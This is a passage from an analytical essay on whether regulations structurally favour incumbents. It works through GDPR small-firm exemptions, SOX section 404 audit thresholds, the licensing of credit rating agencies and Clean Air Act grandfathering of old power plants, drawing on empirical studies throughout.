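Enforcement has been uneven, so the studies measure the law as regulators applied it, which may differ from the law as written. Weak enforcement and high compliance costs could exist in the same country if careful firms pay to comply while others ignore the law, though CNIL argues that critics cannot complain of both. Johnson reports that regulators had published 1,279 fines by September 2022, totalling about €2 billion. Most were for €10,000 or less, and the seven largest were all against Amazon, Meta and Google. Fines have therefore cost the largest technology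 companies far more than anyone else, which partly offsets any advantage the duties gave them. But multinationals can choose which country's regulator takes the lead by locating their European headquarters there, which few small firms can do.

Most of the studies leave out the benefits to privacy. Websites shared data with fewer companies in June 2018, as the law intended, and the lasting fall in outside cookies is also a benefit. CNIL cites one estimate that British consumers would value more control over their data at £1.1 billion a year. CNIL has an interest in defending the law because it enforces it, but its objection to this omission is sound. Without some measure of privacy, we can't tell whether an alternative that was easier on small firms would have protected people equally well.

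### Relief for smaller firms

The EU is moving to widen an exemption based on size. Firms with fewer than 250 employees already had a limited exemption from keeping records of how they process data, and in May 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to firms with fewer than 750. Negotiators raised the limit to 1,000 in June 2026, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms*. To qualify, a firm must also have turnover of no more than €200 million or a balance sheet of no more than €172 million. The European Parliament adopted the package on 24 November 2026, according to Entrevue's *European Union*, but the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, still had to approve it.

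The exemption will probably make little difference. It does not apply if the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, so a firm must still assess the risk before it can stop keeping records. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, expects "barely anything" to change, because many firms will keep the records anyway to understand what data they hold. The Austrian Chamber of Labour, in AK Europa's *Consultation 4th omnibus package opening GDPR*, objects to the exemption on the same grounds, arguing that firms without records will protect data less well. The new 1,000-employee limit could in principle discourage growth, as the French threshold of 50 did, but firms have much less to gain by staying below it.

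A separate set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, would relax some duties for firms of every size. The Council's version of October 2026 would require firms to report a data breach only if it is likely to pose a high risk, and would give them 96 hours instead of 72, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Council's version would also make it easier to use personal data for AI without consent. Critics in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) expect this to help American companies most, because few European firms have enough data or capital to benefit. Parliament had not yet adopted a position in late October.

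None of these changes would help a website judge whether a small supplier complies. The GDPR already provides for codes of conduct and certificates that could do so, and requires regulators to take small firms' needs into account. But Martin and von Grafenstein report that regulators made the procedures so complex that hardly anyone uses them. A simpler certificate with the same standards would protect visitors just as well and make it safer to hire an unknown company. So to the extent that websites dropped small suppliers because they could not check their compliance, Google's advantage was a structural bias, though it came more from how regulators applied the law than from its text. If websites kept Google because its services were better, a certificate would have changed little.

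## A disclosure and audit duty: section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

American law already requires something like that certificate for the accounts of listed companies. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 404 of the act deals with internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. A company might, for example, have one employee approve payments and another record them. The section has two parts:

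- Under section 404(a), managers must assess the company's controls every year and publish their conclusion.
- Under section 404(b), the company's outside auditor must examine the controls too, and report on the managers' assessment.

The auditor's part takes a lot of work. An auditor who only has to check the accounts can ignore many of the controls, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress. An auditor who has to give an opinion on the controls must test their design and whether they work in practice. Managers cannot call the controls effective if there is a serious flaw, known as a material weakness.

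### Why small companies paid more

Congress wrote both duties for listed companies of every size, but the cost did not grow in proportion to size. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* gives median audit fees as a percentage of revenue in 2004, the first year of compliance:

| Market value of company | No report on controls | Report on controls | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $75 million | 0.79% | 1.14% | 0.35 |
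| $75–250 million | 0.35% | 0.56% | 0.21 |
| $250–500 million | 0.26% | 0.40% | 0.14 |
| $500–700 million | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.10 |
| $700 million–1 billion | 0.12% | 0.25% | 0.13 |
| Over $1 billion | 0.07% | 0.13% | 0.06 |

The gap was nearly six times as large for the smallest companies as for the largest. Most companies in the first row did not have to file a report yet, so those that did may have been unusual. But internal costs follow the same pattern. In a 2023 survey that GAO cites, companies with revenue of $1–10 billion spent an average of $1–1.3 million on internal compliance, and companies with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million.

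Section 404's share of the rise in fees is harder to estimate. The magazine *CFO* reported that fees rose by 66% between 2003 and 2005 at companies that had to comply, but also by 42% at companies that did not. The difference of 24 percentage points probably understates the effect, because the new work made auditors scarce and so raised prices for everyone. Chicago Booth's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Led to Pricier Audits for Everyone* describes research finding that increases in nonprofits' audit fees more than doubled, and that private companies cut their use of attested financial reports in bank financing by 12%. Part of the law's burden therefore fell on organisations it did not cover.

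In 2007 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets audit standards, replaced its first standard for these audits with one that dropped procedures it considered unnecessary. To the extent that those procedures burdened small companies more, they were a structural bias, because an audit could be equally effective without them. But Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012), in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, found that small companies still paid proportionately more under the new standard. This remaining burden is a bias only if auditors could have found the same weaknesses for less.

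### How $75 million became the line

The dividing line came from a different rule. In September 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, gave companies less time to file their annual and quarterly reports, but exempted those with a public float below $75 million. Public float is the market value of a company's shares, excluding those held by directors and others who control the company.

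When small companies objected to section 404, the SEC applied the same threshold. Companies above it had to comply for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004. The SEC postponed compliance several times for companies below it, and in 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act permanently exempted them from having an auditor report on their internal controls. Their managers still have to assess those controls.

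### Companies on either side of the line

The postponement let researchers compare companies of similar size that had to comply with those that could wait. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this size cutoff and a second one for foreign companies, which could delay the auditor's part if their float was below $700 million. He found that section 404 made companies report earnings more conservatively, as its designers intended, but that on balance compliance reduced the market value of small companies.

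*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) cites an earlier version of another paper, which reported that audit fees at small companies doubled in the first year of compliance. A later study covered by Accounting Today put the average increase at 107.8% for smaller companies above the size threshold and 86.4% for the largest ones.

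These are first-year costs, from a time when auditors were scarce and the stricter audit standard applied. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed 120 papers and concluded that costs had since fallen. GAO found a median increase in audit fees of $219,000, or 13%, among 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. The sample is too small to represent all companies, but the increase is much smaller than a doubling.

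Comparing companies on either side of the threshold also works only if they did not choose their side. Iliev himself suspected that some had manipulated their float in 2004 to avoid complying.

### Staying below the line

Gao and colleagues studied how companies did this. Using 6,946 annual observations of companies worth $150 million or less, they compared companies below the line with those already above it. The companies already above the line were a useful comparison because they had little to gain by shrinking. Until December 2005, a company could leave that group only if its revenue and float both stayed below $25 million for two years running. The researchers then subtracted the difference between similar groups in 1999–2001, before the law existed.

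After the first postponement, exempt companies were 8.5 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to have a float below $75 million a year later. Those with a float of at least $45 million, which were most at risk of crossing the threshold, cut their investment by 3.3% of total assets relative to smaller exempt companies. The smaller ones did not differ from the comparison group, so the gap seems to come from the larger ones investing less. The larger ones also reduced the number of shares held by outsiders by about 4% and were more likely to pay cash to shareholders.

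A French firm could stay below its threshold by not hiring, but float also depends on the share price. The SEC measured float on only one day a year, at the end of the second financial quarter, so a low share price on that day could help a company stay exempt. In that quarter, the proportion of bad news in exempt companies' announcements was 28.9 percentage points higher than expected from the comparison. The size of this effect is very uncertain because there were only 175 observations. But exempt companies were also 5.4 percentage points less likely to report higher earnings in that quarter, and their earnings then rose unusually fast in the next one. The rule therefore seems to have given some companies a reason to distort the accounts it was meant to make more reliable.

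Companies could also borrow instead of selling new shares, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) points out. Gao and colleagues expected fewer share offerings for this reason, but found no significant change after allowing for other differences between companies.

### The cost of being public

In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) estimated the cost of regulation from bunching below float thresholds. They compared the number of companies of each size with the number before the rules existed. As Columbia Business School explains, a company will give up some value to stay below a threshold only if complying would cost it more, so the amount companies give up indicates the cost. The estimated total is 4.1% of market value for the median listed company and covers several disclosure and governance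 rules, not just section 404. The version published in 2024 gives separate costs for three rules, the lowest being 1.2%.

The method treats anything managers avoid as a cost. But a manager may want to stay below the line to keep an auditor from discovering something embarrassing, and shareholders would count that discovery as a benefit. Gao and colleagues could not separate this motive from a wish to save shareholders money, since either could produce bunching. The 4.1% is therefore best read as the cost of the rules to managers, which may be more than the cost to shareholders.

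Even at that price, regulation explained only a small part of the fall in the number of listed American companies. It affected decisions to go public more than decisions to leave the market. The researchers suggest in a summary for the Cato Institute that this is because some of the costs come at the start, and a listed company cannot get them back.

### What the exemption cost investors

So far the evidence favours exempting small companies, or at least not charging them so much. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, asked what investors lost when the auditor did not look. To estimate the savings, they compared the growth of audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies. They then estimated the harm from exempt companies that reported effective controls when their controls were in fact ineffective. Their totals for 2007–2014 were:

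| Effect of the exemption | Amount |
|---|---|
| Audit fees saved | $388 million |
| Lower operating performance because companies did not fix weaknesses | $719 million |
| Fall in market value delayed because companies did not disclose weaknesses | $935 million |

Adding the last two figures would overstate the loss, because much of the $935 million is a transfer between investors. If a share price falls a year late, whoever sells during that year gains what the buyer loses. The $719 million is closer to a real loss, and it alone is nearly twice the savings.

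The savings leave out the time that managers and staff would have spent with the auditor. In an older survey that GAO cites, auditors' fees made up almost half the total cost of section 404 at companies subject to both parts. If exempt companies had saved all of the other half too, the benefit would have been a little under $800 million, roughly equal to the performance loss. They can't have saved all of it, because their managers still had to assess the controls. The exemption therefore probably cost more than it saved, provided the estimate of hidden weaknesses is about right. That estimate is the least certain part of the calculation because it concerns flaws that companies did not report.

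All exempt companies saved on fees, while the losses came from the ones with bad controls. An honest small company could benefit from the exemption even though exempt companies as a group did not.

Other evidence is more favourable to exemptions. In 2020 the SEC extended the exemption to companies with a float of up to $700 million if their revenue was below $100 million. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit*, compared companies just below and just above the revenue limit and found no increase in material weaknesses, misstatements or suspicious accounting adjustments among the exempt ones. The finding on weaknesses is poor evidence, because a company without an auditor's report may not notice or admit them. The finding on misstatements is stronger, but many of these companies are biotechnology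 firms with hardly any sales, so they have less revenue to misstate than a small manufacturer.

The auditor's report is also an imperfect safeguard. GAO cites a study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned about the companies' controls in only 34% of cases.

### A uniform duty or an exemption

Applying the duty to every company costs small companies a larger share of their revenue than large ones. Exempting small companies avoids this, but some then hold back investment to stay exempt, and investors in exempt companies lose the auditor's check. Those investors may pay less for the shares, in which case the companies bear part of the cost of the exemption. A 2012 law, the JOBS Act, exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years. GAO cites a study showing that companies eligible for this relief sold their first shares at a greater discount than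 similar companies did before the law.

An exempt company can avoid such a discount by voluntarily paying for the auditor's report. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) recommended that the SEC consider making companies disclose whether they had one, and since April 2020 the annual report has included a checkbox for this. But McCallen and colleagues found that companies under the 2020 exemption rarely obtain the auditor's report. Either investors don't value it enough to cover the fee, or managers prefer not to have it.

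A compromise would be to require the auditor's report from small companies every third year. Crossing the size threshold would then add less cost, so companies would have less reason to stay small, and small companies would find it hard to hide a weakness in their internal controls for long. Investors would still be less protected than with an annual report.

### The exemption in 2026

GAO's summary of the rules in June 2025 shows how far the exemption had spread from the original $75 million:

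| Public float | Annual revenue | Auditor's report on controls |
|---|---|---|
| Below $75 million | Any | Not required |
| $75 million to below $700 million | Below $100 million | Not required |
| $75 million to below $700 million | $100 million or more | Required |
| $700 million or more | Any | Required |

Newly listed companies with revenue below $1.235 billion can also be exempt for up to five years under the JOBS Act.

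In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much wider exemption. According to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*, only companies with a float of at least $2 billion that have been reporting for at least five years would need the auditor's report. About 81% of reporting companies would be exempt, though they account for only 6.5% of total float. The SEC would also measure float over ten business days instead of one, and a company would have to be above the threshold for two consecutive years before the duty applied. These changes would make it less useful to publish bad news just before the measurement, but a company that dropped below the threshold every second year would never have to comply.

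A higher threshold gives companies less reason to stay below it, because the added cost of crossing it is smaller relative to their float. The $219,000 increase that GAO found equals 0.29% of a $75 million float. Even if the auditor's report cost $1 million a year at a company with a $2 billion float, that would be only 0.05% of the float. But a higher threshold also exempts many more companies from the auditor's check, including some that few people would call small.

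Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, told the SEC in a comment letter that Congress had designed the relief for newly listed companies as a temporary step towards full duties, and that the proposal would make it the permanent default. He also questioned whether the SEC has the authority to do this. The Dodd-Frank exemption refers to the SEC's own categories of company, so the SEC can widen it by redefining them, but Georgiev doubts Congress meant to allow a change this large. The SEC was still considering the comments in October 2026, and Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework* gives the first half of 2027 as the earliest likely date for a final rule.

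## A licence: official recognition of credit rating agencies

Section 404 gave auditors a lot of work by making their opinions compulsory. American financial regulation did the same for credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a company or government is to repay its debts, but it also determined which agencies' opinions counted.

In 1975 the SEC began using ratings in its net capital rule, which sets how much capital brokers must hold against losses on the securities they own. A broker needed less capital for a highly rated bond. Without some limit, anyone could have set up an agency that rated everything AAA, so the SEC accepted only ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", a term it did not define. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), SEC staff decided that the three dominant agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, were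 nationally used and therefore qualified.

Other rules came to depend on ratings too. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) mentions capital requirements for banks and insurers, and rules that stop some investors from holding bonds rated below BBB, the lowest "investment grade" rating.

### A circular test

An agency had to be widely used to gain recognition, but investors had much less reason to use an unrecognised agency. Suppose a broker must hold capital worth 7% of a bond's value if a recognised agency rates the bond highly, and 15% otherwise. On a $100 million holding, the high rating reduces the required capital by $8 million. If capital costs the broker 10% a year, the rating saves it $800,000 a year.

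Bond issuers usually pay for their own ratings. In 2008, S&P charged up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed for most transactions, or $212,500 on a $500 million bond. A new agency without official recognition could have lost the business even if its ratings were free, because the lack of recognition would have cost a single large broker more than the issuer saved in fees.

An unrecognised agency could still build a following among investors who wanted its opinion for their own analysis. The SEC recognised four more agencies between 1975 and 2000, but mergers left only the original three. Fitch merged with IBCA in 1997 and in 2000 bought Thomson BankWatch and Duff & Phelps, which had already absorbed the fourth.

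The SEC proposed a definition in 1997 but acknowledged in a 2003 letter that it had never acted on the proposal. *SEC Heeds Rating Agencies Survey* (Accounting Today, 2003) reports that nearly two thirds of corporate finance staff surveyed in November 2002 wanted the SEC to clarify how it recognised agencies. Enron had collapsed by then, and because the agencies had been slow to lower its rating, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act ordered the SEC to study them. In February 2003, a month after sending its report to Congress, the SEC recognised a fourth agency, the Canadian firm Dominion Bond Rating Service (now DBRS).

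### Opening the register

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced informal recognition with registration. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration of nationally recognized statistical rating organizations*, an applicant must describe its methods and organisation and provide statistics on its ratings' past performance. The SEC has 90 days to register the applicant or start proceedings to refuse it. It must register an applicant that meets the requirements unless it finds, for example, that the applicant lacks the money or managers to produce ratings with integrity.

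The process remains partly circular. Most applicants need statements from at least ten large institutional investors that have used their ratings for three years. This is much easier than proving national recognition, because an agency knows how many users it needs, but it must still find them before it has a licence.

There were ten recognised agencies by 2008, and the SEC counted 11 in a notice of June 2026. It estimated in the same notice that the registration rule takes 2,322 hours of work a year. That is apparently the total for all the agencies, or about 211 hours each, so the form itself is a small barrier.

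Congress then tried to make the licence matter less. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings, as the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2013) notes. But the states regulate insurance, and insurers still commonly use ratings from registered agencies to work out how much capital they need.

### Why three agencies still dominate

In 2007, when registration had just begun, the three largest agencies accounted for 98.8% of all outstanding ratings. At the end of 2023 they still had 94.15%, according to the SEC (2025). The other agencies' combined share grew from 1.2% to nearly 6% in those 16 years.

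The total hides large differences between types of borrower, because government bonds account for 77% of all ratings:

| What the agencies rate | Share of the three largest | Largest other agency |
|---|---|---|
| Government securities | 98.9% | KBRA, 0.6% |
| Financial institutions | 88.7% | DBRS, 5.9% |
| Other companies | 86.4% | Egan-Jones, 6.7% |
| Asset-backed securities | 67.2% | DBRS, 22.9% |
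| Insurance companies | 58.6% | A.M. Best, 33.4% |
| All ratings | 94.2% | DBRS, 3.0% |

Agencies' shares of outstanding ratings also change slowly, since a bond may last for decades. In some markets, newer agencies now rate a large part of new issues. Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) rated 63% by value of the commercial mortgage-backed securities that private issuers sold in 2023, compared with 50% for Moody's and 38% for S&P. These shares add up to more than 100% because issuers often buy more than one rating. The three largest agencies still collected 91.9% of the industry's revenue that year.

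Reputation can explain only part of the established agencies' advantage. Investors can't check a rating until the bond has had time to default, so a new agency needs many years to prove itself. It should do better with newer kinds of debt, where the established agencies have no long record either. This is roughly what happened. In 2022 and 2023, DBRS and KBRA each rated between 43% and 55% of securities backed by unsecured consumer loans, while none of the big three reached 26%. But DBRS also rated 88% of student-loan securities in 2023, and these are a much older product, where the established agencies' longer records should have helped them.

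Investors' own rules also favour the big three. Contracts with fund managers often require ratings from particular agencies, and many name Fitch, Moody's and S&P. Some bond indices include only bonds that specified agencies have rated. Index funds, which buy what is in an index, grew from 21% of the assets in long-term funds in 2011 to 43% in 2021. KBRA told Congress that many companies won't buy bonds without the specified ratings. It has an interest in saying so, but Fitch's history supports the claim. Until July 2005, the Lehman bond index ignored Fitch's ratings and classified each bond by the lower of S&P's and Moody's. It then switched to the middle of the three ratings, so when only one of the other two rated a bond as junk, Fitch's rating decided whether it counted as investment grade.

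The old licence may have shaped those private rules. It did not create the three agencies' lead, since they were already dominant in 1975, but for three decades it gave anyone drafting an investment mandate a good reason to name them. Those references stay in thousands of private contracts even after regulators delete them from regulations. The licence's influence is difficult to test, because a fund manager might have chosen the same three agencies on reputation alone.

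Insurance offers the best clue as to whether private mandates or reputation do more to hold back newcomers. Insurers often use private ratings, which an agency shows only to the borrower or to selected investors. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) reports that these made up 25% of the securities filings that insurance regulators reviewed in 2023 and 42% in 2024. Small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80% of them. Newcomers can evidently win business when a regulation accepts any registered agency and no private mandate restricts the choice. This suggests that mandates matter more than reputation, unless insurers prefer these agencies because they give higher ratings.

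### A limit on dependence

Some of the rules that came with registration also burden small agencies more than large ones. The SEC acknowledged that its Dodd-Frank rules for rating agencies could create barriers to entry, although it let agencies adapt some requirements to their size.

Another rule prohibits an agency from issuing ratings requested by a client that provided 10% or more of the agency's revenue in the previous year. Moody's ratings business earned $2.9 billion in 2023, so a client would have had to pay about $290 million to reach the limit. At an agency with revenue of $20 million, a client would reach it by paying $2 million. An agency with ten or fewer clients will always have at least one at or above the limit.

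The risk is also greater when an agency depends on one client, because it then has a strong reason to please that client. The limit on client concentration is therefore not a structural bias in itself, but a start-up needs some way to get through its first years. The SEC has granted temporary exemptions, including one to KBRA. In March 2026 it refused one to Egan-Jones, which had received an unusually large request for ratings from one client, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026).

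### Whether competition makes ratings kinder

Issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate them, and they want high ratings. More agencies could therefore lead to more lenient ratings, as agencies compete for issuers' business. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, which issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 but about a third by 2007.

Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in transport. Becker and Milbourn asked whether S&P's and Moody's ratings changed more in the industries where Fitch gained more. They allowed for differences between firms, permanent differences between industries, and changes that affected every industry in the same year.

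As Fitch's share grew, S&P's and Moody's ratings moved closer to AAA, explained less of the variation in bond yields and became worse at predicting default. In one version of the default test, Becker and Milbourn used only S&P's ratings and compared companies rated below investment grade with investment-grade companies. The lower-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years where Fitch's share was low (at the 25th percentile), but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high (at the 75th percentile).

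If 10% of the lower-rated companies defaulted in both cases, about 1.3% of investment-grade companies would default in the first case and 4.5% in the second. A pension fund limited to investment-grade bonds would take more than three times the risk in the second case without breaking its rules. But investment-grade companies rarely default, so a few defaults can change this ratio a lot.

Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that competition gives agencies less reason to protect their reputations. Suppose an agency can earn an extra $10 million this year by inflating ratings, with a 20% chance that investors find out and stop trusting it. If its future profits are worth $100 million, the expected loss is $20 million, so the agency does better by rating honestly. If competition reduces those profits to $40 million, the expected loss falls to $8 million, which is less than the gain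 from inflating ratings.

Something else about these industries may have both attracted Fitch and raised ratings. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's share and growth in an industry's borrowing or profits. Accounting figures predicted default just as well where Fitch had a large share, so default had not become harder to predict there. They also replaced Fitch's actual share with one predicted from its 1995 share alone, which later events could not have influenced. This does not rule out lasting differences between industries that made their ratings change differently over time. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, allowed for unobserved industry effects and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings.

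Even if Becker and Milbourn are right, their result is weak evidence about the effects of licensing new agencies. Fitch had been a recognised agency since 1975, so they measured stronger competition between existing licence holders. Their study also covers only corporate bonds, which S&P and Moody's rate publicly whether or not the issuer pays. An issuer of more complicated securities can prevent an unwelcome rating by withholding information, which gives it more power to shop around for a favourable one.

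Evidence from other markets is mixed. Research that Becker and Milbourn cite found that ratings of insurers became more informative when S&P entered a market that A.M. Best had dominated. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which studied ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS did. DBRS seems to have used relatively lenient ratings to enter the market. The study also found that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

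### What a licence for assessors has to specify

A closed licence might therefore protect investors in one respect, by keeping agencies profitable enough to value their reputations. If so, open registration might protect investors less. But this could justify at most a limit on the number of agencies, not an undefined test for choosing them. The SEC could have published its criteria in 1975 and required the same quality from every agency, so the advantage that the vague wording gave the three agencies was a structural bias.

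Published criteria should measure how well an assessor works, not how many people already use it. For example, a new rating agency could rate a few hundred existing corporate bonds from public information, and the regulator could compare those ratings with market prices and, later, with defaults. A provisional licence, perhaps with a temporary exemption from the 10% rule, would let the agency earn money while it built a record. This kind of test would work less well for complicated securities, because the agency would need private information from issuers to rate them.

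The regulator also needs a deadline, and should have to give reasons if it refuses. The 2006 act ended the indefinite waits possible under the old system, but it does not guarantee approval. In August 2026 the SEC declined to register Egan-Jones (2026) for asset-backed and government securities. The company said it expected to be able to address any concerns, which an applicant can do only if it knows what they are.

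Open entry makes protection against leniency more important. Registered agencies must publish performance statistics and their rating histories, but outsiders generally cannot see the reasoning behind private ratings, the fastest-growing kind. The SEC has no power to regulate an agency's methods, but it can check whether the agency follows its own procedures. Its examiners found that one small agency's performance targets encouraged analysts to work as fast as possible regardless of quality. Such checks need staff, and PYMNTS's *SEC Staffing Levels Dip 18% Under Trump* reports that the divisions overseeing investment and credit ratings lost the most staff in the 2025 cuts.

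The more direct remedy is to stop issuers from choosing their own assessor. The same problem could arise with licensed verifiers if AI developers choose them. A public body could assign each bond to a registered agency and collect the fee from the issuer. The SEC sent Congress a report on assigned ratings in December 2012, but issuers still choose. An agency with guaranteed work would have little reason to do it well, so the public body could give more work to agencies whose past ratings had proved accurate, while reserving a small share for new ones.

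## Old plants and new: the US Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act of 1970 put strict federal limits on pollution from new American power plants and left existing ones largely exempt. The existing plants gained an advantage just by being built early, much as the established rating agencies kept their lead partly because newcomers found it hard to get a licence.

Exempting what already exists is called grandfathering. Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022), in *Still your grandfather's boiler*, trace the word to voting laws of the Jim Crow era. States set up high barriers to voting but let people avoid them if a grandparent had been eligible to vote. In practice, this test based on the past exempted white citizens and not black ones, without naming either group.

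### Why owners kept old plants open

In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited large new coal boilers to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million BTU of heat from the coal they burned. Sulphur dioxide damages the lungs and causes acid rain. Amendments in 1977 added a permit process called New Source Review and led to a stricter standard. In effect, each new coal plant needed a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the exhaust gas. States could still restrict old plants, but these limits were generally more lenient.

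Lawmakers expected the exemption to matter less as old plants closed, because they thought a coal plant lasted about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 plants then more than 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But Bialek and colleagues found that over 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018. Revesz and Lienke, in *Struggling for Air*, argue that legislators did not foresee that costly requirements for new plants would keep old ones running.

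An owner replaces a plant when the savings from running a new one would cover the cost of building and financing it. Suppose an old plant costs $20 million a year more to run than a new one, and the gap grows by $2 million each year as the old plant ages. A new plant costs $40 million a year to build and finance. Without a pollution rule, the owner replaces the old plant after 10 years, when the gap reaches $40 million.

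| Rule | When the owner replaces the old plant |
|---|---|
| No scrubbers | After 10 years |
| New plants need a scrubber costing $12 million a year | After 16 years |
| New plants need a better scrubber costing $20 million a year | After 20 years |
| All plants need the $12 million scrubber, which costs 30% more at an old plant | After about 8 years |

The exemption is the same in the second and third rows, but it is worth more in the third because the standard for new plants is stricter. Tightening that standard therefore gives owners a stronger reason to keep their oldest plants.

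In 2003 the EPA estimated the cost of installing a scrubber at $25–150 million for a 100-megawatt boiler and $65–162 million for a 650-megawatt one. Much of the cost was therefore fixed, which made small new plants especially unattractive.

### How much longer the old plants lasted

Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, studied 44 private utilities from 1969 to 1983. They estimated that regulation delayed the replacement of old plants, making the utilities' equipment 3.29 years (24.6%) older on average. But they found no significant effect of that extra age on emissions, and estimated that emissions would have been 34.6% higher without regulation.

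The study has two weaknesses as a test of grandfathering. It measured the strictness of regulation by the spending of each state's air quality agency, which is a rough guide to what a particular plant had to do. It also ended in 1983, six years after the 1977 amendments and before many exempt plants had reached the age at which their owners would normally have closed them.

*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of Bialek and colleagues' study, is a more direct test. It compared exempt coal boilers with those subject to New Source Review, allowing for differences in state sulphur rules. The exemption reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. If those rates held for 20 years, 72% of exempt boilers would still be operating, compared with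 44% without the exemption. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours (48 days) a year, because electricity is cheaper to produce without a scrubber.

Exempt boilers are older by definition, so the effect of the exemption is hard to separate from the effects of age and design. The researchers could partly separate them because the rules took effect at different dates for boilers of different sizes and uses. They estimated the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. The 2022 version of the paper estimated up to $65 billion, so the damage estimate is much less reliable than the finding that old boilers stayed open longer.

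*The Clean Air Act, the Electric Utilities, and the Coal Market* (Thomasian, 1982), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, projected that utilities would emit 21 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 2000 under the strict standard for new plants. New plants would emit only 1.6 million tons, and older plants would emit the rest, about 92%. Under the looser 1971 standard, new plants would emit 2.4 million tons more, but the total would rise by only 1.8 million. Older plants would therefore emit 0.6 million tons more under the strict standard, which would cancel a quarter of the improvement at new plants.

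The effect may not carry over to industries where pollution control is cheaper. Bialek and colleagues cite a study of printing and paint factories that found no significant link between the exemption and the age of the facilities.

### The trouble with "major modifications"

An old plant lost its exemption if its owner made a "major modification", so lawmakers could reasonably expect plants that lasted unusually long to come under the rules when their owners rebuilt them. But according to the Cato Institute's *New Source Review*, Congress never spelled out what counted, and the EPA mostly settled the question in informal talks with owners. By the late 1980s some of Duke Energy's exempt plants were often or always out of service, according to documents from a court case against the company. The documents show that between 1988 and 2000 Duke replaced or redesigned parts of these plants, at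 several times the original cost of the whole generating unit.

In the 1990s the EPA began to enforce the test more strictly, which gave owners a reason to avoid improvements, much as French firms had a reason not to hire a fiftieth employee. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, found that stricter enforcement reduced capital spending at the exempt plants most at risk of losing their status. They found no discernible effect on emissions or on other inputs, although they had suspected that plants would become less efficient and dirtier.

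In 2018 the EPA proposed a looser test. Legal Planet's *EPA's Return to Bush-Era Clean Air Act Reforms Sacrifices Agency's Duty* (2019) objected that the change would in effect exempt polluting equipment at coal plants. New Source Review still treated new and existing boilers differently in 2025, when Bialek-Gregory and colleagues published their results.

### A percentage instead of a limit

The 1971 standard let utilities choose how to meet the 1.2-pound limit. The cheapest way was often to burn low-sulphur coal, most of which came from the West. Ohio Edison told a court that every Ohio utility covered by the act had chosen low-sulphur coal over scrubbers, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1979).

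The 1977 amendments also required new plants to remove a percentage of the sulphur. Under the EPA's 1979 standard, a plant had to remove 90% and stay below 1.2 pounds, or remove 70% if that brought its emissions below 0.6 pounds. The text named no region or technology, but in practice only a scrubber could remove that much.

Thomasian gives figures for two coals burned in the same 500-megawatt plant. If the plant runs at 70% of capacity and uses 10,000 BTU per kilowatt-hour, the figures correspond to uncontrolled emissions of 6 pounds and 0.5 pounds per million BTU.

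| | High-sulphur coal | Low-sulphur coal |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions without a scrubber, tons a year | 91,980 | 7,665 |
| Removal required in 1979 | 90% | 70% |
| Emissions with a scrubber, tons a year | 9,198 | 2,300 |

Both plants comply once they have scrubbers, although the high-sulphur plant emits four times as much as the low-sulphur one. A plant that burned the low-sulphur coal without a scrubber would break the rule, even though it would emit 17% less than the high-sulphur plant with one.

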